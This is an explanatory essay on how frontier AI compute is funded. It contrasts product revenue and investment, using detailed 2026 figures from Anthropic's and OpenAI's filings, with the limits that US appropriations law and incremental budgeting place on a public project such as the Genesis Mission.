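# Annual appropriations and product revenue as ways to fund frontier AI compute

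## Two ways to pay for frontier compute, and the argument about them

The companies that build the most capable AI systems pay for computing power with product revenue and with the investment that revenue attracts. Governments fund large research projects through appropriations. A legislature votes a sum, usually for one year at a time, and the agency in charge cannot commit more than that. A government that built its own frontier AI project and sold nothing would depend on these votes, and one objection to the idea is that appropriations could not keep pace with product revenue.

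Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, spent $5 billion on short-term computing capacity in the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue was $17 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains that the company buys this capacity when demand exceeds what it has under long contracts. Anthropic made the purchase even though it contributed to an operating loss, and it did not need a legislature's approval.

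Meanwhile, Darío Gil, the US Energy Department's under secretary for science, had spent months asking Congress for more funding for the Genesis Mission (Wilkinson, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, 2026). Gil runs the mission, then one year old, which aims to build "the world's most powerful scientific platform" (Department of Energy, *The Genesis Mission*, 2025). He was also denying reports that his office was diverting research funds to it (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026). Genesis is a platform for scientists and doesn't compete with Claude, so this is not a controlled comparison, but a public frontier project would also have to ask Congress for money.

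### What the money buys

Frontier compute means the chips, data centres and electric power that a developer needs to create and run the best models of the day. Chips and the equipment around them make up about 80% of the cost of a data centre, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). The chips are specialised processors, and a large developer may use several makes at once. Anthropic, for example, uses chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon.

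The building and its power supply cost less but take longer. A developer has to find a site, get permits, build, and secure a grid connection large enough for a small city. The developer usually borrows to do this, and lenders want to see a tenant first. The tenant's promise to pay lets other companies finance the capacity, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*. Tenants therefore sign years before the capacity is available. Anthropic has already signed for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, and some of its power terms run for 20 years, about four times as long as its chip leases.

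A buyer of frontier compute therefore has to make binding commitments long before it knows how much it will need, and find more cash at short notice if it guessed too low. Budget law makes both awkward for a public agency, and explaining why requires four terms that people outside government tend to confuse.

### Permission, promise and payment

An appropriation is a law that lets a public body commit and spend up to a stated sum for a stated purpose and period. For example, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), a draft bill for fiscal year 2027, would give the International Trade Administration $590 million for its trade work, of which $102 million "shall remain available until September 30, 2028". The agency would have to commit the rest by the end of the fiscal year or lose it.

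Such a law gives the agency budget authority. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2005), defines this in its budget glossary as legal authority to enter into financial obligations that will lead to outlays, now or later. An obligation is a binding commitment, typically a signed contract. An outlay is the payment that settles it. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) counts an outlay when an agency issues a cheque or transfers the cash.

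Suppose an agency wants a $3 billion computing cluster and will pay the supplier $1 billion a year for three years. Congress can fund this in two ways.

| $ billion | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Congress votes the whole price at the start* | | | |
| Budget authority | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Obligation | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Outlay | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *Congress votes a third each year* | | | |
| Budget authority | 1 | 1 | 1 |
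| Obligation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Outlay | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The supplier is paid the same amounts at the same times either way, but the contracts differ. If Congress appropriates the whole price at the start, the agency can sign for the full cluster on the first day, and the later payments need no further vote. Even one-year money works for this, since US agencies have five more years to pay bills on commitments they made in time. If Congress appropriates only a third, the agency can firmly promise only a third. The advocacy group Protect Democracy summarises the Antideficiency Act as forbidding federal bodies to incur obligations before an appropriation or beyond its amount. Congress can grant exceptions, but without one the supplier carries the risk that the second and third billions never arrive, and will presumably charge for that risk or sell to somebody else.

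Appropriations are only one form of budget authority. GAO lists three others: authority to borrow, authority to sign contracts ahead of an appropriation, and authority to spend what an agency collects. The last is the closest thing in federal law to product revenue. For example, the same Senate draft lets the International Trade Administration keep and use $12 million in fees, but a project that sold nothing would have no fees to keep.

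### The budget year

The US fiscal year starts on 1 October, so an official who learns in December 2026 that her project needs twice as many chips as planned is already in fiscal 2027. Her agency sent its fiscal 2028 request to the White House budget office around September, after bargaining internally through the spring and summer, and by December the figures are close to final. The President is due to send the combined request to Congress by the first Monday in February 2027.

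Congress then starts on its own version, and is supposed to set an overall total in a budget resolution by mid-April. Each chamber's appropriations committee divides the total among its twelve subcommittees, which each hold hearings and write one bill. The House and Senate must pass identical texts, and the President must sign them, by 1 October 2027. If our official missed the fiscal 2028 request, her next regular chance is fiscal 2029, with money available in October 2028 at the earliest, 22 months after she noticed the shortage. A separate authorisation act may set up the programme and name a sum for it, but it normally provides no money.

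The Senate bill that covers the National Science Foundation also covers NASA, the Justice Department and the census, and the committee had $81.06 billion for the whole bill, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*. An extra billion dollars for computing has to come out of something else in the same bill, unless the committee's leaders take it from another subcommittee.

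All of this assumes that Congress passes its spending bills on time. That Senate draft is dated 12 November 2026, six weeks into the fiscal year it would fund. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025) records that a year earlier Congress had finished none of the twelve bills by 1 October. When bills are late, Congress either passes a continuing resolution or lets funding lapse. A continuing resolution is a stopgap that usually holds agencies near last year's rate and bars them from starting anything new. If funding lapses, most of the affected work stops.

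Congress also sometimes passes supplemental appropriations outside the annual budget cycle, and a President can amend a request. An agency should therefore expect the 22 months in an ordinary year, but a government that treated the shortage as an emergency could provide the money sooner.

In most parliamentary systems, the government has a majority in the chamber that votes on spending, so its budget normally passes largely as proposed and American-style shutdowns are almost unknown. The European Union sets spending ceilings for about seven years at a time, with the unanimous agreement of member governments and the consent of the European Parliament, and then adopts yearly budgets within them. This makes its funding steadier but hard to increase before the period ends.

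### How a company counts its money

Recognised revenue is what accounting rules let a company count as earned in a period because it delivered the service then. Run-rate revenue is recent sales scaled up to a full year. According to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026), Anthropic multiplies usage fees from the last 28 days by 13, then adds monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12. A company with $2 billion in usage fees over those 28 days and $500 million a month in subscriptions would report a run rate of $32 billion, even if it had earned a third of that over the past year.

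When sales are rising, a company's run rate exceeds its recognised revenue. Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion at the end of October 2026, while its third-quarter revenue multiplied by four was about $68 billion. Neither figure is the amount available for chips, because revenue also has to cover wages and other expenses. Recognised revenue is the safer figure to compare with a public budget.

A compute commitment is a contract to buy or lease future capacity, and the buyer often has to pay whether or not it uses that capacity. Reporters working from the same prospectus put Anthropic's total commitments at figures from $542 billion (Forlini's lower figure) to as much as $750 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reached the higher figure by including deals to lease chips. Some of the contracts depend on another company's financing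 or permits, which is another reason to treat the totals with caution.

In budget terms, a compute commitment is an obligation with no appropriation behind it. Anthropic has signed commitments well ahead of expected demand, as Kahn points out, while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. A federal agency that committed money before Congress appropriated it would ordinarily violate the Antideficiency Act. No similar law stops a company from promising money it has yet to earn, so it can keep doing so until suppliers, lenders or shareholders stop believing its forecast.

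### The funding argument

These differences are the basis of the funding argument, the argument that a public project which sells nothing would fall behind in spending. It has six premises, and a different kind of evidence would count against each.

1. *The frontier demands fast-multiplying spending.* It would count against this if the cost of a leading model levelled off, or if a developer could stay close behind the leaders on a small and steady fraction of their budgets.

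2. *Product revenue, and the capital it attracts, can supply that spending.* Sales need not cover the whole bill. Anthropic (2026) raised $65 billion in May 2026, partly to expand compute for growing demand. The premise fails if sales stall while commitments fall due and investors decline to cover the gap.

3. *Annual appropriations for a single project rarely grow that fast.* One counterexample would show that such growth is possible. To overturn "rarely" would take several, preferably in peacetime and over several years running.

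4. *Budget fights interrupt public projects for reasons that have nothing to do with them.* Evidence that big projects come through late budgets and shutdowns with little delay would weaken this. So would evidence that companies suffer comparable interruptions when capital markets turn.

5. *Rising costs put public projects at political risk.* When a company's compute bill rises because it has more customers, the customers help to pay. When a public project's bill rises above its baseline, the cost and schedule its sponsors approved, the increase is an overrun that somebody has to defend. Cases of legislatures absorbing large overruns and finishing the project would count against the premise.

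6. *No legal design cures problems 3 to 5 for a project that sells nothing.* This is a universal negative, so one working design would refute it, provided the money both grew quickly and stayed secure.

The conclusion is that companies will outspend such a project. Even if all six premises are true, this conclusion could be false if governments capped private spending on compute or took over some of the companies' capacity. A project that was outspent might also avoid falling behind if it spent its money better, though premise 1 leaves limited room for that.

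The argument depends more on how fast each budget grows than on how large it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leading companies triple their spending every year while a legislature raises the public budget by 10% a year. If both start level, the companies are spending about twenty times as much after three years. If the public project starts with ten times the companies' budget, it loses the lead in a little over two years. In general, if public spending starts at *k* times private spending, it stays ahead for ln *k* / ln(*g*/*a*) years, where *g* and *a* are the yearly growth factors of private and public spending. If the companies double their spending each year instead of tripling it, the tenfold lead lasts nearly four years.

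A single very large appropriation, like one for a wartime crash programme, would keep the government ahead of private companies for a time. Whether that is long enough depends on how long private spending keeps multiplying. No company can triple its spending indefinitely, and if the growth stopped in year two, the crash programme would still be ahead.

Some premises also matter more than others. If premise 1 is false, a steady budget is enough and the other premises hardly matter. If premise 2 is false, the companies slow down as well. If both are true, premise 3 is the most important, because a project whose budget cannot grow will be outspent even if every bill passes on time and no cost rises. Premises 4 and 5 matter most to someone who thinks a legislature could be persuaded to approve the growth at least once.

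### Cannot pay, or will not vote

People who dispute the funding argument often misunderstand each other because they confuse the claim that a state cannot afford frontier compute with the claim that a state will not reliably approve growing amounts of money for it every year. The argument depends only on the second claim.

The claim about affordability may be true for a small country, but it looks weak for the United States. Anthropic, a leading AI company, has purchase and lease obligations of $70.7 billion for the 12 months after September 2026, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Discretionary budget authority, the part of federal spending that Congress sets through its yearly bills, was running at about $1.56 trillion for fiscal 2026, so this one company's obligations for the year would be under 5% of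 it.

This point does not answer the claim about votes, however. The same $70.7 billion is nearly nine-tenths of the total in the Senate bill that funds NASA, the National Science Foundation, the Commerce Department and the entire Justice Department, so a rich state can have the money even when no subcommittee has room for it in its bill.

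## How product revenue pays for compute, and when it falls short

### How fast the cost of the frontier grows

In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of training the most expensive AI models had multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016. Epoch counted the chips and electricity for a model's final training run, spreading the price of the chips over their working life. It left out the cost of serving customers.

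Capital spending is a broader measure and has grown more slowly. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent roughly $400 billion on data centres and other long-lived assets in 2025, about 1.6 times as much as in 2024. Some of that paid for ordinary cloud computing and, in Amazon's case, warehouses.

A single fast-growing company can be well above both rates. According to Dina's *'We must pay Google the difference'* (2026), Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill was $7.33 billion in 2025, three times the 2024 figure. AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026) reports that the bill for the first nine months of 2026 was 329% higher than for the same months of 2025.

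The funding argument depends heavily on which growth rate is used. In the earlier example, the public project with a tenfold head start would stay ahead for about six years if private spending grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, for three years at a factor of 2.4, and for only 20 months at Anthropic's recent rate. Anthropic can't sustain that rate for long, because it started from a small base and three more years of such growth would push its annual compute bill past $3 trillion. The industry-wide rate is probably a better guide to the next decade, though even then spending doubles about every 18 months.

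So premise 1 holds, but only for the frontier and in a weaker form than Anthropic's figures alone would support. A developer content to match last year's models can do so for less each year, because chips and training methods keep improving.

### The loop from sales to compute and back

Companies pay for compute through a cycle of sales and investment. A developer sells access to its models and spends much of what is left, after the cost of running them for customers, on research. As sales grow, investors buy shares at a price that assumes far larger sales later, which can give the developer more cash than its customers have ever paid it. The developer uses that cash to show suppliers it can pay, and signs contracts for computing capacity several years ahead. It uses the new capacity to train better models and serve more people, and if customers like the new models, they buy more.

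Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, provides the data to quantify most of these steps. The company amended it three times in November.

### What a dollar of sales pays for

Tully reported that Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times the $1.16 billion of a year earlier. Its revenue in the third quarter was higher than in the whole first half. Its compute bill grew more slowly than its revenue until the summer.

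| Period | Revenue, $ billion | Compute and infrastructure, $ billion | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, full year | 4.6 | 7.3 | $0.63 |
| 2026, first quarter | 4.7 | 3.3 | $1.40 |
| 2026, second quarter | 11.6 | 5.6 | $2.10 |
| 2026, third quarter | 17.0 | 9.8 | $1.70 |

The compute column includes research as well as service to customers. The third-quarter compute cost is calculated from compute gross margin, the share of revenue left after all compute costs. AdValorem put that margin at 42% in the third quarter, down from 52% in the second.

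*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) says Anthropic credits the improvement up to June to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity it had committed to in advance. The company had bought a fixed amount of computing power and then found far more customers for it, which works only until the capacity runs out. In the third quarter, Anthropic had to buy the $5 billion of short-term capacity described earlier at prices well above those in its long contracts. This purchase made up about half of its compute bill for the quarter.

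Press accounts differ on how Anthropic divides its compute between customers and research. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers. Kahn's figure of $2.4 billion for serving customers is consistent with this, but his figure of $9.7 billion for research computing exceeds Downing's total. The $9.7 billion is most likely Anthropic's entire research and development expense, including salaries. If so, about $6.5 billion of compute went to research and other internal uses.

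On those figures, each dollar of sales in the first half of 2026 paid for about 15 cents of computing for customers and 40 cents of computing for research and internal use. Staff and everything else cost another 50 cents or so, which left an operating loss of about four cents. A public project without customers would have to match only the 40 cents of computing for research and internal use.

Headlines also reported Anthropic's far larger net loss for the half-year, which was $80.7 billion, as Rijo noted. Nearly all of it came from an accounting rule. The company had issued notes that convert into shares. As the company's value rose, so did the value of the notes, and it had to book the increase as an expense although it paid out no cash. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash over the same six months, of which it spent only $482 million on property and equipment.

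### Money raised on sales that have not happened yet

Anthropic had $20.3 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2025, by Dina's account, and $122 billion by the middle of 2026, by Tully's. Its operations supplied about $3.5 billion of that roughly $100 billion increase, after capital spending. Almost all the rest was outside capital, the second source named in Premise 2 ("product revenue, and the capital it attracts").

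The largest single sum was the $65 billion round in May, which valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). The research firm PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 to justify that price. Sales would have to grow by 50 to 60% a year until then, from the third quarter's annualized rate of about $68 billion. PitchBook also estimated that a fair price would be 70 to 81% lower if Anthropic's gross margin fell below 35%. Investors who pay such prices are relying on a forecast, and they can quickly withdraw their support when it changes.

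Anthropic had raised $141 billion by late October and still had $131 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The reserves mostly serve to reassure suppliers that Anthropic can pay for capacity it has ordered for later years.

The stock market listing in November added more. On 17 November, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78, which would have raised at most $64 billion. *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company then sold 980 million shares at $83 for $81 billion, ahead of the first day of trading on 19 November. About $79 billion of that went to Anthropic and the rest to existing shareholders. The sale raised $17 billion more than the top of the published range within roughly two days, whereas an agency seeking that much extra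 would normally wait for the next budget.

In late October, Tully reported that the sale was expected to value Anthropic at $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion and raise about $100 billion. A few weeks later, it valued the company at only $1.5 trillion, amid worries about an AI bubble and the removal of Nvidia's chief executive. In a worse month, the sale might have raised much less or been postponed.

Anthropic's suppliers have also promised it money, on terms that Zinner sets out:

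- Google will provide up to $20 billion more, on conditions that include revenue targets. If Anthropic misses them, Google can defer the money tied to them.
- Amazon will provide up to $15 billion in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity under their commercial agreements.
- Broadcom, which leases equipment to Anthropic, offers a credit line for the rent. Forlini puts it at $42 billion.

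Such deals help while sales are rising. Google's deal offers the least protection in a slump, because Anthropic would be most likely to miss its revenue targets when it most needed the cash.

### What Anthropic has promised to buy

Press totals for Anthropic's compute commitments differ mainly because reporters counted different contracts. The final prospectus totals come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) and a later report by the same outlet.

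| Total | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $475 billion or more | Cloud computing contracts only | Kahn |
| $518 billion or more | Contracts with six partners over a decade, from a draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September | Dina |
| $542–567 billion | $417 billion of contracts, plus an estimated $125–150 billion for capacity that starts in 2028–2031 | Forlini |
| $630 billion | Seven service agreements and equipment leases | Tully |
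| Up to $750 billion | Cloud contracts plus chip leases | Kahn |
| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, including leases that have not started and deals signed after 30 September | EconoTimes |
| $900.9 billion | The same, as of the 10 November amendment | EconoTimes |

The last figure is the best measure of Anthropic's total obligations. Substantially all of it is for compute and infrastructure, but it omits arrangements with no fixed price, which the company expected in early November to cost another $150 billion to $175 billion. Forlini's total includes an earlier version of that estimate, so subtracting her total from the later figures wouldn't show how much Anthropic added.

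Anthropic's contracts also grew between the draft that Reuters saw in September and the amendment of 2 November. Its commitment to Google rose from $111.1 billion to $121.3 billion, and its commitment to Microsoft rose from $31.4 billion to $44.9 billion. The maximum value of its agreements with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, rose from $84.5 billion to $120.5 billion. These increases alone total about $60 billion.

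In a bad year, the hardest commitments for Anthropic to cut would be its $276.2 billion in minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which it owes whether or not it uses the capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). The payments fall due only as the suppliers deliver. Anthropic can leave these agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach, although it can also drop some Microsoft capacity if that capacity never arrives. The SpaceXAI deals are much easier to leave. After initial terms that end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, so $120.5 billion is the most Anthropic would pay under them.

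Estimates of the firmly committed share of all the contracts range from 70% to about 80%. Reuters found that about 80% of Anthropic's $518 billion was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Tully classed 70% of his $630 billion total, or $441 billion, as non-cancellable. In the 2 November amendment, $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion was in arrangements that someone could end or that depended on unmet conditions, which leaves about $680 billion, or 76%, firmly committed.

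At the end of June, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub, so other companies will build and own most of the computing equipment it uses. Under a scheme called Anthropic Direct, partners find the land and power and run data centres reserved for Anthropic. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company expects the scheme to replace expensive short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity.

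Anthropic's spending will far exceed its current revenue. The $70.7 billion due in the 12 months to September 2027 is already slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion in costs by the end of 2030, which leaves an average of about $117 billion a year after September 2027. To earn $1.70 for each dollar it spends in those years, as it did in the third quarter, it would need sales of about $200 billion a year, roughly three times the present level.

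By June 2026, customers had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of future services from Anthropic, according to Kahn. Tully's figure for the company's non-cancellable commitments is about 40 times that. Anthropic has tried to narrow the gap by offering lower prices to customers who accept multi-year deals with a minimum spend.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at a conference in December 2025 that if the company buys too little capacity, its customers go to competitors, and if it buys too much, it may be unable to pay. He said it plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, EconoTimes reported. That means Anthropic tries to buy an amount it could afford in all but the worst tenth of cases. Outsiders can't check how it estimates those cases, and it has little history to base them on because it grew 14-fold in a year.

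### Do better models bring more sales?

Anthropic attributes its growth to new models and products that led customers to use more, according to EconoTimes. Its customer figures are consistent with this explanation. By September 2026, about 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the past year, up from 950 a year earlier. Rijo reported that net revenue retention, which compares existing customers' current spending with their spending a year ago, was about 900%. The previous year's customers were therefore spending about nine times as much in total, although a few very large buyers could account for much of the increase.

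Quarter-on-quarter revenue growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter, from 144% in the second. Price cuts on new models and contract discounts reduced the increase by about $600 million. Mowshowitz attributed the slowdown partly to users disliking several of Anthropic's releases and being impressed by a rival model from OpenAI. If that is right, model quality drives sales, and a developer can fall behind within a few months even if it has the compute.

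Some of the growth also depends on a few customers. Dina reported that two customers accounted for nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, so either one could have erased months of growth by leaving or cutting its spending. Anthropic warns investors that its spending may not bring in more revenue.

Premise 2 has a weakness because a developer controls how much compute it orders, but it can't make customers prefer its model to a competitor's or pay last year's prices for it.

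### OpenAI's flat autumn

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its losses widened. Its annualized revenue was flat at about $50 billion through the end of November, nearly 20% below plan, which implies a planned figure of a little over $60 billion.

A higher run-rate figure for September is disputed, but it can be roughly checked against quarterly revenue. A run rate of $50 billion means sales of about $4.2 billion a month. If OpenAI had already reached that in September, its sales in July and August would have averaged only $2.9 billion a month, so they would have had to jump by more than 40% in one month. If September's run rate had been $60 billion, for example, sales would have had to double in a month and then fall by a sixth to reach November's level.

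That could happen, for example if a very large customer signed up and then left. But a figure so high seems more likely to include something that recognised revenue leaves out, such as contracts signed but not yet in service, or sales money that goes to a partner. It is proper to track those amounts, but they don't measure the same thing as the $10 billion, so the quarterly revenue is the better guide to what OpenAI could spend.

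Premise 2 fails if sales stop growing and investors refuse to cover the gap. OpenAI's sales have stopped growing, at least for now. According to Ortutay, OpenAI does not plan to sell shares to the public until 2027, so until then it depends on private investors and lenders. They may well keep paying. Anthropic was losing more than a dollar for every dollar of sales in 2025, and investors gave it $65 billion five months later.

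Still, OpenAI's few months of flat sales are enough to show that revenue does not automatically rise with the cost of frontier AI. OpenAI is one of the two largest independent developers, and its sales went flat soon after the quarter in which, according to Mowshowitz, it had been gaining on Anthropic.

### If sales fell by 30%

A simple example shows how long contracts affect a company in a slump. A hypothetical developer has sales of 100, compute costs of 60 and other costs of 35. It uses 15 units of compute to serve customers and 45 for research. These proportions are close to Anthropic's. Sales then fall by 30%, the compute needed to serve customers falls with them, and the developer can cancel only 30% of its compute contracts.

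| | Before | After, keeping all compute | After, cancelling all it can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Compute costs | 60 | 60 | 42 |
| Other costs | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Profit or loss | +5 | −25 | −7 |
| Compute left for research | 45 | 49.5 | 31.5 |

The developer loses money even after it cancels every contract it can. To break even, it would also have to cut a fifth of its other costs, which are mostly staff. If all its compute contracts had been flexible, it could have cut compute by 30 units and returned to a profit of 5, with 19.5 units left for research.

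In the middle column, a developer with enough cash to keep all its compute would have 10% more of it for research than before, because the customers it lost would no longer be using it. In the short run, a fall in sales therefore reduces the developer's cash but doesn't necessarily slow the development of new models. Research suffers when the cash runs out, or when the developer loses confidence and starts cancelling compute.

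Anthropic's figures give a sense of how long that might take. Suppose its sales drop to 30% below their third-quarter level and stay there, which would bring in about $48 billion a year. Suppose too that it manages to cancel 30% of its commitments in every future year, raises no new money, and holds its costs other than compute at about $23 billion a year. (That is the third-quarter rate without a one-off $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations.)

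Anthropic would be about $25 billion short in the first year. From late 2027, when more of the large contracts begin, the shortfall would be about $57 billion a year. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to Nolan, and the share sale brought in another $79 billion. Together these would last until about the end of 2030. Without the share sale, the money would run out about a year earlier. The money would also run out in 2029 if Anthropic kept the share proceeds but cancelled nothing.

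Its compute bill would keep rising throughout those years, to about twice the third-quarter rate, because it had signed the contracts before the slump. A company with large reserves and long contracts can therefore keep increasing its spending for several years after its customers stop increasing theirs. This supports the funding argument, since the slump most likely to help a public project catch up might take years to reduce private spending.

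The calculation is optimistic in assuming that suppliers would keep building for Anthropic if its sales collapsed. Many of them still have to borrow to build, and lenders would scrutinize Anthropic's ability to pay. Some of the capacity might never be built, in which case Anthropic would save money but lose the growth. The calculation also leaves out cuts to staff and attempts to raise money at a lower share price, both of which Anthropic would almost certainly make, so in that respect it is too pessimistic.

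### Developers with a profitable parent

Google depends less on this loop because its parent company, Alphabet, makes more than $100 billion a year in profit, mostly from advertising, and can pay for its Gemini models out of that. If Gemini's sales disappointed, Alphabet could keep going without raising money from new investors. Anthropic and OpenAI have no such business. SpaceXAI is somewhere in between, as part of a rocket and satellite company that raised about $75 billion from a share sale in June.

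The difference matters because a crisis at the independent developers would leave much of the compute in place. Google is one of Anthropic's largest suppliers as well as a shareholder and competitor. If Anthropic failed to pay, Google would lose revenue and some of the value of its Anthropic shares, but it would still have the chips in its data centres and could use them for Gemini. A government that hoped to catch up during an AI bust might end up competing with Google alone, which would have more chips available for its own models than before.

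Advertising profits have limits too. Alphabet's capital spending was about $91 billion in 2025. If it multiplied by 2.4 each year, the rate Epoch found for training costs, it would pass $500 billion in 2027, several times what Alphabet earns. Long before that, Alphabet would have to slow its spending growth or raise outside money on the promise of future AI sales, as Anthropic does now.

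## How fast a legislature's budget for one project can grow

The four big technology companies raised their capital spending by about 60% in 2025. To keep pace, a legislature would have to raise a public project's budget by about 60% one year and again the next. Premise 3 is that this rarely happens.

### Why last year's figure matters so much

Members of an appropriations committee have a few months to review thousands of programmes, so they can't work out from scratch what each one deserves. They mostly accept last year's figure and argue about the change. Political scientists call this incremental budgeting. It also avoids many disputes, because each programme's supporters have already fought for last year's figure and would fight for it again.

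Large increases are harder still because each subcommittee can spend only its share of a limited total. Federal law also capped that total from 2012 to 2021 and again in 2024 and 2025. The House committee's bill for energy and water, which funds the Energy Department, would raise spending by $768 million to $62.5 billion in fiscal 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026). Doubling a project's budget from $10 billion to $20 billion would take 13 times that increase. Unless the subcommittee got a bigger share of the total, it would have to take the rest from nuclear weapons, dams and the national laboratories.

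The same bill shows how strongly last year's figure influences the new one. The table compares the President's requests for four agencies with the House committee's recommendations. The figures come from the Congressional Research Service and, for the Office of Science, from the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026).

| Agency | Fiscal 2026, $ billion | President's request | House committee |
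|---|---|---|---|
| Army Corps of Engineers | 10.4 | −36% | −6% |
| Bureau of Reclamation | 1.7 | −22% | +13% |
| Office of Science | 8.3 | −13% | +3% |
| National Nuclear Security Administration | 25.4 | +29% | +7% |

The requests ranged from a cut of more than a third to a rise of more than a quarter, but the committee's figure was always within 13% of last year's. Even the agency that builds nuclear warheads got only a quarter of the increase the President wanted for it. The White House proposed deep cuts to NASA, but House appropriators kept the agency at last year's $24.4 billion, according to The Planetary Society's *House Appropriators advance key NASA funding bill*. Incremental budgeting therefore limits both cuts and increases, which suits a project that only needs to survive better than a frontier AI project, which would need to grow.

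### Mostly creeping, occasionally jumping

In *The Politics of the Budgetary Process* (1964), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky used figures on 37 domestic bureaus over 12 years, or 444 yearly budgets. Of these, 233 were within 10% of the previous year's budget. Only 31 differed by 50% or more, counting both increases and cuts.

Davis, Dempster and Wildavsky (1966) turned the idea into equations in *A Theory of the Budgetary Process*, using data on 56 civilian agencies from 1947 to 1963. They proposed that an agency asks for a fixed multiple of what it got last year, and that Congress grants a fixed fraction of what the agency asks for:

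- request = *β* × last year's appropriation + a random error
- appropriation = *α* × request + a random error

On average, the budget then grows by a factor of *αβ* each year. An agency that always asks for 10% more than last year's budget and gets 95% of its request grows by 4.5% a year, since 1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045. Davis and his colleagues fitted the equations to each agency separately and found that simple rules like these described most of them closely. The close fit is less impressive than it sounds, because last year's value predicts almost anything that grows smoothly well. They also found that an agency's multiples sometimes shifted abruptly, often soon after a new administration took office.

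In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner calculated the annual percentage change in inflation-adjusted US budget authority for each of about 60 spending categories since 1947, and put all the changes into one histogram. If budgets responded to many small, independent pressures, the histogram should look roughly like a bell curve. Theirs had a much taller peak and much fatter tails, meaning that very small and very large changes were more common than in a bell curve, and moderate changes were rarer.

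Their explanation is that legislators can attend to only a few subjects at once. Legislators leave most programmes alone while problems build up, then overreact when some event forces a programme onto the agenda. Jones and Baumgartner compare this to an earthquake, in which friction holds two plates still until the strain is too great.

Large jumps do happen, so a legislature can double a project's budget. But in this research's account, the jumps come from bursts of attention, which don't last. Private spending on frontier compute has been multiplying year after year, and a public project would need several jumps in a row to match it.

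One weakness in both studies is that they measure agencies and spending categories, which are bigger than individual projects. Natchez and Bupp (1973), in *Policy and Priority in the Budgetary Process*, found that individual programmes within the Atomic Energy Commission rose and fell far more than the agency's total suggested. A small AI project could therefore grow quickly within an agency whose total budget is steady, by taking money from other projects. A large project would run out of other projects' money to take. The Office of Science, the Energy Department's main research arm, has about $8.3 billion a year to spread over ten national laboratories, so it couldn't fit a $10 billion AI project even if every other experiment closed.

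### The Genesis Mission's first year

President Trump founded the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. It was compared to the Manhattan Project from the start but came with no new money. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, points out that the order told the energy secretary to identify computing resources that the government already had or could get through industry partners.

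The Energy Department announced $320 million for the mission two weeks later. Lockwood lists $79 million of this as going to SciDAC, a long-running programme for scientific software, and $16 million to DIII-D, a decades-old fusion experiment. He concludes that the department had relabelled existing work. In March 2026, the department invited applications for another $293 million. Lockwood believes it took this money from other offices' research budgets, gave it the Genesis name and let those offices' researchers compete to win it back. First-phase grants were for less than $1 million over six to nine months, and second-phase grants were for about $5 million over several years. Grants of this size are normal for research but very small for buying compute.

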